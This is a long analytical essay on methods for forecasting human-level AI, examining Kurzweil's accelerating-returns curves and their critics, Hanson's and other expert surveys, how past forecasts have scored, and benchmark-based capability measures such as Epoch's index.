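Unlike Vinge and Yudkowsky, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil backed his forecasts with charts of past data. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology improves ever faster because each generation of tools helps people build the next. He relied on two curves, one for the amount of computing that $1,000 would buy and one for the shrinking time between major changes in natural and human history. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) developed both curves further.

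*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's two best-known predictions. He expects AI to match people at every task by 2029 and people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with their machines. He calls the second event the Singularity. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he explains that the word refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, and not to anything becoming infinite.

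### Computing per $1,000

Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers, starting with the machines used in the 1890 US census. For each one he divided calculations per second by price in constant dollars, which gives a progress variable with equal units and a true zero. On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted the formula

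S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is calculations per second per $1,000. This is a *double exponential*, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. The implied doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2045, but S never reaches infinity.

Kurzweil estimated the computing power of one brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book, rounds this to 10¹⁶ and keeps the formula. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain in 2023 and of ten billion brains in 2049.

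The 2029 date therefore allows a few years after the hardware becomes cheap. Kurzweil expected researchers to finish reverse-engineering the brain in that time, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports. For 2045, he multiplied 10²⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 by a trillion dollars of annual spending on computers to get 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. His book says computing will reach this level in the mid-2040s, but the formula in its appendix doesn't reach 10²⁶ until 2049. For 2045, the formula gives about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains instead of a billion.

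Kurzweil was right that his estimate of the brain's computing capacity hardly affects the date when $1,000 of computing matches one brain. Simulating every neuron in detail might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his estimate, but the formula reaches that level less than nine years later. The assumption of ever-faster doubling matters much more for the date when $1,000 matches ten billion brains. If the doubling time had stayed at the formula's value for 2000, $1,000 would still match one brain in 2026, but it would not match ten billion until 2066.

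The unit also changes partway along the curve. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil counts the simpler calculations that neural networks use, which he says cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones. He estimates that this brings the early dates forward by about six years.

### Where the second exponential comes from

Kurzweil's growth hypothesis starts with two assumptions. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

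V = c₁·W and dW/dt = c₂·V

Together these give ordinary exponential growth. To get acceleration, he adds total spending on computing, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge then grows in proportion to N·V, so

dV/dt = c₁·c₂·N·V

The growth rate of V is now proportional to spending, so the hypothesis can be checked against historical spending. In the fitted formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the twentieth century. Spending should therefore have risen 3.4-fold too, but it rose far more. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) counts 6,700 calculating machines built in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, an increase of more than a hundredfold over a period in which the formula's growth rate rises by 28%. Steeply diminishing returns to spending could explain the difference, but Kurzweil's equations don't include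 them.

The appendix offers a second derivation, from a network effect, and also considers dW/dt = W², the rule behind Yudkowsky's explosion. Kurzweil rejects that rule because infinite knowledge seems impossible with finite matter and energy, and because the data match a double exponential. But if he chose his equation to match the data, the data can't count as independent evidence for it.

### Moore's law and the cost of a calculation

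People often treat Kurzweil's curve as a form of Moore's law, which has meant several things. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) traces the changes. Gordon Moore wrote in 1965 that the number of components on chips with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and a doubling time of two years. Others later changed the doubling time to 18 months and applied the law to processing power, then to whole computers, and then to the price of computing. Over forty years, doubling every year gives a result about 100 million times larger than doubling every three years.

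Tuomi also showed that a chip's date can depend heavily on the rule used to assign it. The 16-kilobit memory chip became available in 1976, but based on the number shipped, one could equally date it to 1983. A chartmaker who states no rule can choose whichever dates make the points line up. Using Intel's list of its own processors, Tuomi found that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33 months, and every 54 months in the Pentium families of the 1990s. Counts later jumped because Intel began putting memory, which packs transistors more densely, on the same chip.

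Tuomi's 2003 paper "Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change" disputed that Kurzweil's own evidence showed accelerating growth. Tuomi's transistor counts are not a direct test, since Kurzweil had already rejected that measure in favour of speed per dollar, but they give an idea of how sensitive Kurzweil's dates are to the doubling time. The economist Arnold Kling remarks that Tuomi's data suggest a doubling time closer to three years, a very significant difference for forecasts as long as Kurzweil's. Starting from the formula's value for 2000, the computing power that $1,000 buys must double 22 times to match one brain, which would take until 2066 at three years per doubling.

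Nordhaus measured almost the same quantity that Kurzweil did, using 253 devices. He defined computing power as the speed at which a device performs standard tasks. One unit is the speed of a person calculating by hand who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. The cost of a unit fell by a factor of seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. The table shows how long the cost took to halve, calculated from his growth estimates, alongside the doubling time that Kurzweil's formula gives for the middle of each period.

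| Period | Nordhaus: cost halves in | Kurzweil's formula: power per dollar doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | no clear decline | 4.1 years (1900) to 2.4 years (1945) |
| 1945–55 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Both series show very rapid growth, but in Nordhaus's the growth rate jumps in about 1944, declines for forty years, and jumps again in the mid-1980s. A double exponential, whose growth rate rises smoothly, can pass close to most of the points on such a chart and still get the growth rate wrong in most periods, and Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 depends on the growth rate.

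Nordhaus warns that his early figures may contain large errors, since he had reasonably reliable price and performance data for only 12 technologies from before 1940. He also had to change the tasks as machines improved, from addition to modern benchmarks. To see whether this had distorted the index, a colleague ran simple sums on a 1.7 GHz Dell. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person on this test, compared with 410 billion times in the index. The measure therefore seems sound, at least for arithmetic, and the disagreement with Kurzweil is about how the index grew.

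Data since then count against the second exponential. Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, his own data for that year fall short by two orders of magnitude. Starting from the formula's value for 2000, this means computation per dollar doubled about every 18 months, more slowly than in the 1990s. At that pace, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one brain in about 2033 and of ten billion brains in about 2083.

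The size of the gap depends partly on which calculations one counts. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in 2025 at $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ calculations per second at standard precision. Nvidia advertises more than 3 × 10¹⁵ for the lower-precision arithmetic that some neural networks can use. Even at the higher figure, and ignoring the cost of the rest of the computer, the card delivers about a thirtieth of what the formula predicts for its price.

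### A straight line through all of history

Kurzweil's second curve tracks "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method. In his 2001 account, the first shifts took billions of years, those of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and by 1000 CE a shift took only a century or two. He estimated that the rate of progress was now doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Adding up ten decades, each at its end-of-decade rate, gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. This total has no agreed unit, because Kurzweil gives no rule for deciding what counts as one paradigm shift.

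*The Singularity Is Near* plots such milestones on two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next. The points fall close to a straight line from the origin of life down to the personal computer.

A line like this is easy to produce. If someone lists events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the earlier event, so the points lie exactly on a straight line. Any list that becomes more detailed towards the present in this way will also produce a straight line. People know more about recent events and tend to think them more important, so a historian in 1900 with the same habits would have found history accelerating towards 1900.

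On such a line, the gaps between events shrink in proportion to the time left before the date the chartmaker calls the present. This is hyperbolic growth, as in von Foerster's population equation, and the chart's design sets the blow-up date at the present. The line can't yield a date of 2045 because the axis covers only years before the present. Hyperbolic growth also conflicts with a rate that doubles every decade, which would be exponential.

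A chartmaker can also change the apparent trend by choosing how to group events. Kurzweil's chart treats the telephone, electricity and radio as one milestone, followed by the computer and then the personal computer. If the combined milestone falls in 1882, the first electronic computers in 1945 and the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, the gaps are 63 and 32 years, and history seems to speed up. Listing the telephone (1876), Edison's power station (1882) and Marconi's radio (1895) separately makes the gaps 6, 13, 50 and 32 years, and history seems to slow down.

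Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked his own events by plotting fifteen lists compiled by other people. The physicist Theodore Modis had gathered nearly all of them for his articles on the growth of complexity. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) replied that the lists were much weaker evidence than Kurzweil supposed. Only one, the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, covered the whole period with dates. Modis had added the dates to a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. Both were heavily influenced by the other twelve. One list came from a biology class assignment on a web page that had since disappeared. Kurzweil's fifteenth "independent" list was an average of thirteen of the others.

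Using other people's lists answers the accusation that Kurzweil chose the events himself, but neither using the lists nor averaging them removes a bias that all the compilers share. Any reasonable list would show that human societies change faster than species evolve, which hardly anyone would deny. Finer claims about the rate of change, especially the recent rate, are harder to support. Modis calculated that the next milestone after the internet, which he dated to 1995, was due in about 2008 if the exponential trend continued, or in 2033 if change followed an S-curve. Nobody can say which was right, because people could disagree about whether the smartphone, for example, counts as the 2008 milestone.

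### Modis's ceilings

Modis also criticized the growth hypothesis itself. He argued that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and that Kurzweil's double exponential came from dividing an S-curve for processor performance by another for falling prices. Such a ratio can look like accelerating growth for a while and then slow down. The slower growth in computing per dollar since 2000 is at least consistent with this explanation.

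Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but he held that a new one takes over when the old one reaches its limits, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and that the sequence as a whole stays exponential. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, accepted that S-curves follow one another but said that slow periods separate them. Nordhaus's series partly supports both views, since the cost of computing fell much more slowly between 1975 and 1985 but still halved about every three years.

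Modis was less convincing when he tried to locate the ceiling. Kurzweil wrote of the "knee" of an exponential, where growth becomes explosive. Modis correctly objected that an exponential has no knee, since every stretch looks the same once the vertical axis is rescaled, but he then used the knee in his own argument. From three examples, he estimated that it occurs at between 3% and 28% of the final ceiling, and concluded that nothing could grow more than a hundredfold after 2045.

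Later evidence counts against all three examples. Modis put the ceiling for world population at 9 billion, but the United Nations now expects a peak more than a billion higher. He fitted an S-curve to total US oil production, but annual production later reached new records as companies drilled for shale oil. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow at most about 30-fold, but the best chips of 2022 had more than 60 times as many as the largest processor of 2006.

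*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* objects that many technologies have violated the law of accelerating returns and that Kurzweil doesn't mention them. Passenger jets, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Like Chislenko's complaint about fashionable curves, this objection weakens the general law more than the forecast about computers, which requires only that computers keep improving.

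### Allen and Greaves on software

These disputes about hardware do not settle whether computing per dollar is a good proxy for intelligence. Kurzweil himself called the required hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In *The Singularity*, a talk published by the website Edge, he acknowledged that people doubted the software more than the hardware.

In "The Singularity Isn't Near" (*Technology Review*, October 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that software as capable as a person would require a scientific understanding of how the mind works, which faster computers don't supply. They also expected a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. They noted that existing AI programs were good at single tasks but brittle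 outside them. They thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

The first argument, that computing per dollar does not track what Kurzweil wanted to forecast, is an objection to the measure. The complexity brake is a rival growth hypothesis, in which understanding grows ever more slowly. But Allen and Greaves had no data series for it, and nobody had proposed a unit of understanding that would make it possible to collect one.

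Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month, in "Don't Underestimate the Singularity". He cited a report to the White House about a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes and much of the brain repeats the same patterns.

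The planning example shows that software can improve as fast as hardware, but it concerns one kind of problem, for which mathematicians already knew what a correct answer looked like. Allen and Greaves were writing about problems that nobody knew how to state. The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's initial design needs to be, but it gives little evidence of how hard that description is to find, since even a short computer program can take decades to discover.

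Engineers trained neural networks, which became steadily more capable as the amount of computing grew. Neither side foresaw this approach, and Kurzweil had expected engineers to reverse-engineer the brain. The result favours his belief in hardware over Allen and Greaves's insistence on understanding, because engineers still have no scientific theory of the mind. But much of the growth in computing has come from companies spending more money, with data centres that cost billions of dollars, and a chart of how much computing $1,000 will buy doesn't include that increase in spending.

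The forecast for 2029 consequently looks much better in December 2026 than the curve it was based on. Besides proving theorems, AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still can't do everything that any human can, especially physical work. Kurzweil also has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor on a narrower version of the forecast. IEEE Spectrum describes it as a bet that an AI will pass as human by 2029. Under its rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people, spending two hours with each.

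## Extrapolating from experts' estimates of progress and dates

Kurzweil could measure hardware progress in calculations per dollar, but nobody had a unit for progress in software, which was Allen and Greaves's concern. In 2012 Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, tried to get around this by asking researchers how far their own fields had come. Other surveys ask researchers to predict a date.

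### Hanson's question about the past twenty years

Hanson asked researchers what share of the distance from their subfield's abilities twenty years earlier to human abilities it had since covered, and whether progress had sped up. For the area he knew best, he guessed 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. If that was typical, he wrote, AI had "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

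Hanson put the question informally to about fifteen people between 2012 and 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists their answers, most of which fall between 5% and 10%. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning, and Murray Shanahan gave 10% for knowledge representation. One researcher gave less than 0.5% for explanations that humans can understand. Two said computers had already passed people at constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that obey a set of rules.

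To turn such an answer into a date, divide the twenty years by the share covered. At 5%, the whole distance takes 20/0.05 = 400 years. Someone who gave that answer in 2012 had already seen 20 of those years, and another 8 passed before 2020, so the time left from 2020 is

400 − 20 − 8 = 372 years

This is also the median for Hanson's whole sample in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. It puts human-level AI in 2392, while an answer of 10% would give 2192. These dates assume that progress continues at its past average rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. AI Impacts warns that a few fast subfields might be enough, or that some necessary subfields may not exist yet.

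The sample has obvious weaknesses. Open Philanthropy's review of early surveys lists "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of selection without objective criteria. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) notes that Hanson collected the answers in conversation and that they agree with his views. The respondents also disagreed about whether progress was steady. Of the nine who answered that question, four said it was speeding up, three said it was constant and two said it was slowing down.

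### A percentage without a unit

A bigger and better sample would not fix the problem with the question itself. Suppose someone invests $1 at 10% a year and wants $10 billion, which takes about 241 years. After 217 years the investor has $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, and the other nine-tenths takes only 24 more years. Someone who extrapolated linearly from the first tenth would have expected the whole thing to take 2,174 years.

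The same fortune can also be measured by its logarithm, which counts how many times the money has multiplied by ten. On this scale, the investor is a tenth of the way there after 24 years, on reaching $10, and a straight line from that point gives the right date. Both $10 and $1 billion can therefore fairly be called "a tenth of the way." Hanson's respondents had no agreed scale. One might have counted the test problems that programs could solve, and another the ideas that were still missing.

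Critics of the method also calculated how much growth in computing power its straight-line extrapolation would require. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold over the two decades that Hanson first asked about. If progress is to continue as before, the conditions that produced it should continue too. A thousandfold increase every twenty years for 372 years would multiply computing power by about 10⁵⁶.

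A more careful version treats spending and the price of computation separately. If spending grows with the world economy at 3.5% a year, it rises by a factor of more than 10⁵. If the price of a calculation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar buys 10⁴⁸ times as many calculations. Together, these increase the calculations in a training run by a factor of about 10⁵³. Training GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020, took roughly 10²³ calculations, so this extrapolation reaches human-level AI when a training run uses about 10⁷⁶ calculations.

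All the sunlight that has ever hit the Earth could power only about 10⁵⁵ elementary operations, even if each used the theoretical minimum energy at room temperature. Evolution produced human intelligence within that limit, so 10⁷⁶ can't be a sensible estimate of the number of operations needed. If computing stops growing long before then, the twenty years of progress Hanson asked about are a poor guide to the centuries that follow.

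The critics concluded that progress toward human level is probably much faster over the last part of the distance than the first, at least when people judge distance by how impressive a system looks. Most people would probably rate a machine as clever as a chimpanzee at well under 90% of human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary history had passed, and their brains are more than a tenth the size of ours.

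A defender could reply that AI progress is limited by ideas rather than computing power, and that 10⁷⁶ calculations is just what would happen to be available by the time researchers had the necessary ideas. This reply is reasonable in general, but it fits poorly with Hanson's other views. He has suggested that researchers find better algorithms largely because better hardware lets them explore more of them. He has also converted his estimate of centuries of AI progress into about twenty doublings of the world economy, which treats progress as dependent on growing resources.

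### Hanson's defence and the larger samples

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explained why he trusted the method. He said that people thinking about something distant and abstract rely on simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, they may feel sure of a happy marriage but unsure how the next week with their partner will go. A researcher who has spent twenty years on hard problems knows which obstacles remain, so Hanson considered that person's view of past progress more reliable than a guess about AI in general. He added that past experience would stop being relevant if the field entered a different regime.

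This is a good reason to trust researchers' memories, but it doesn't justify extrapolating in a straight line, because someone can remember every unsolved problem and still have no way of knowing how long the remaining work will take.

AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016, about progress since each had joined their subfield. Applying the same arithmetic to 107 answers gave a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's sample. Two-thirds of respondents said progress was accelerating. Experience accounts for some of the difference, because the eight people with at least twenty years in their field gave a median of 142 years, while those with less than ten gave a median of 24.

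Hanson had deliberately asked only veterans. They may have better judgement, but acceleration alone could also produce the pattern. Suppose a field covers 2% of the distance in one decade and 8% in the next. A veteran of both decades would accurately report 10% in twenty years, which at that rate leaves 180 years to go. A colleague who arrived halfway through would report, also accurately, 8 of the remaining 98 points in ten years, which leaves about 112 years.

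When researchers answered the question again in 2023, the median fell to 19 years. A direct question in the same survey about the date of human-level AI gave 24 years. According to Hanson's theory, thinking about concrete obstacles makes people more cautious, but here the concrete question gave the earlier date. This doesn't entirely refute him, because the 2023 figure isn't limited to veterans.

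Some of the original estimates can now be checked. In 2013 Claire Cardie estimated that natural language processing had covered 20% of the distance to human-level performance in twenty years, which extrapolates to an arrival date of 2093. Within about a decade, language models could translate, summarise and answer written questions as well as most people. Aaron Dollar estimated less than 1% for robotic grasping, and robots are still much clumsier than people. The estimates ranked the two fields correctly, but the extrapolated date for language was decades too late.

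Hanson later gave a median of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, based partly on a different progress variable, the share of the world's pay that goes to AI instead of human workers. This is a much better measure because it has equal units and a true zero. He wrote that the share was very low and rising very slowly. The share is still low. The podcast host Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning over $50 billion a year by mid-2026, about 0.05% of world output. But their combined revenue had been growing at an annual rate of 700% for six months. Wiblin also calculates that Anthropic's revenue alone would equal world output in early 2028 if it kept growing at its recent pace, so a well-defined variable can still give an absurd forecast.

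### Asking researchers for dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest surveys of experts' estimated dates. The surveys covered 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues. About one in six of the people contacted took part.

Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt. The table shows the year by which respondents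 overall gave each milestone a 50% chance of arriving, along with results from a similar 2016 survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date experts give for machines being able to do every occupation should therefore be about the same as the date they give for every task, or earlier. Instead it is 69 years later in the 2023 survey and more than a century later in the 2022 one.

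Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest case first may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. That would fit Hanson's account of concrete and abstract thinking, and he has cited this kind of inconsistency as a reason to distrust direct questions about dates.

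Experts' estimates depend on the form of the question, even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought the milestone was 50% likely, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 20 years ahead. In 2023 the first group's answers put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

A precise definition therefore doesn't guarantee that people have the same event in mind. Reporting that "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" means choosing one definition and leaving out another that looks nearly equivalent. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* combines the two into a single date of 2073. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* prefers a range, with a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048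 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range shows how uncertain the answers are, but pooling them doesn't reveal which event the respondents were imagining.

The dates also move in odd ways. The date for every task stayed near 2060 for six years, and a separate 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, also got 2060. The date then moved 13 years closer between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's launch. Yet 15 of the 18 narrower milestones covered by all three surveys in the table had later expected dates than in 2016.

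The newest comparable results, from April and May 2026, appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They come from a panel, described in Karger, Murphy and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that can outperform a strong professional (the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave 2050 for the arrival of such a system, and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

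Those years assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. An overall chance of 50% therefore requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The median expert put the conditional 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, so the overall 50% date is somewhere around 2057.

The panel's definition leaves out physical work and is easier to meet than "every task", yet its date is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047. The two surveys asked different people about different events, and the panel members were also predicting their own future agreement, so the later date doesn't mean that experts became more pessimistic.

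### How the forecasts have scored

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950, to look for a track record. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. The data column that was supposed to identify experts recorded what kind of argument each prediction relied on, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The clustering at around twenty years doesn't depend on that column, and it suggests that many predictors chose a comfortable distance from the present.

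Forecasts of narrower milestones are easier to score. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey against what had happened by 2023 and found that, at the broadest level, the experts had got the pace "just right". Forecasters did worse in a tournament that began in 2022. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

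The tournament also compared people with simple formulas on all 38 questions that had been settled, including those on climate and weapons. Individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. Even their combined forecasts, which were much more accurate, did not clearly beat it. This supports extrapolation, at least over two or three years and for quantities that someone already measures. But many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which are easier to predict by extending a trend.

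Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the results for 2025 with the median forecasts of 421 people, who predicted specific numbers a year ahead.

| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
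| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were fairly accurate on most benchmarks but less accurate on real-world effects. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion, and even threefold growth would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

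The same forecasters had a median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, says their accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for that date. But people who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it sooner. People can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle the date. Epoch AI also describes the milestone as covering every task, apparently including robotics, while AI Futures Project limits it to cognitive tasks.

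Forecasts for 2026 can't be fully scored until the year ends, but some already look too cautious. In the spring, the expert panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by December. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Mathematics produced a bigger surprise. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, which averages about 4% a year. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that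 the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as writing that a week earlier forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035.

An early success doesn't prove that a 60% forecast was wrong, but the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected progress in mathematics to take much longer. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem.

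## Benchmark indices and task time horizons as measures of AI capability

Hanson's respondents had to judge progress from memory, but researchers also have thousands of recorded scores on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that every new AI model can attempt. Forecasters often plot these scores against release dates and extend the line. Two progress variables built from test results have become especially popular. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a capability index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR publishes time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The index has risen in roughly a straight line, while the time horizon has grown exponentially.

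### What a percentage score measures

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Lizka Vaintrob (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that this percentage usually has no natural unit, because the designer decides which tasks to include and how much each one counts. Suppose an AI system climbs one level of difficulty each year. On a benchmark with 20 tasks at each of five levels, its score rises by 20 points a year. If the designer instead writes 5, 5, 40, 40 and 10 tasks for the five levels, the same system scores 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%. Progress then seems to speed up sharply in the third year and slow sharply in the fifth.

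Vaintrob uses the example of FrontierMath, whose three main tiers contain 300 problems. A model that solves half of them is not halfway to automating mathematics. If the best score rises from 30% to 50%, models have solved 60 more problems, perhaps because they improved at mathematics in general or because they learned one skill that 60 similar problems required. To find out which, someone has to look at the problems. Even the ranking of models is somewhat uncertain, since one model can solve more of the standard problems than another but fewer of the hardest ones.

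She would still use percentages to rank models loosely and track milestones, but not to extend a trend or detect a speed-up. She has more confidence in measures with their own units. Some estimate real quantities, such as METR's time horizons, the time people save by using AI, or the profits an AI agent earns. Others are exact within a narrow activity, such as Elo ratings in chess. She also has fewer concerns about benchmarks with a carefully chosen sample of tasks, such as GDPval, in which judges compare AI and human versions of typical office work without knowing which is which. Beyond benchmarks, she recommends data on AI use, investment and economic effects, which arrive later but are generally more meaningful.

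Vaintrob doubts that combining many benchmarks would cancel out their individual distortions, because the distortions are probably not independent. People tend to build new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index is an attempt to combine benchmarks in a principled way. No single benchmark covers the whole history of language models, since early models score zero on the hard ones and recent models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using the many cases where several models took the same test. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark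 is

score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability, which is the number the index reports.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope. If its tasks are all about equally hard, α is high and a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

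Psychologists use similar formulas, called item response theory, to design exams. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together. The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not assume the steady rise found over time.

Turning the formula around gives a capability from a score:

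C = D + ln(score/(1 − score))/α

Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2. Model A scores 90% and model B scores 60%:

A: C = 1.5 + ln(0.9/0.1)/2 = 1.5 + 2.20/2 = 2.60

B: C = 1.5 + ln(0.6/0.4)/2 = 1.5 + 0.41/2 = 1.70

Model A is 0.9 units ahead, about the gap that Ho and colleagues found between GPT-5 (2.65) and GPT-4o (1.77). For real models, estimates of C use at least four benchmarks.

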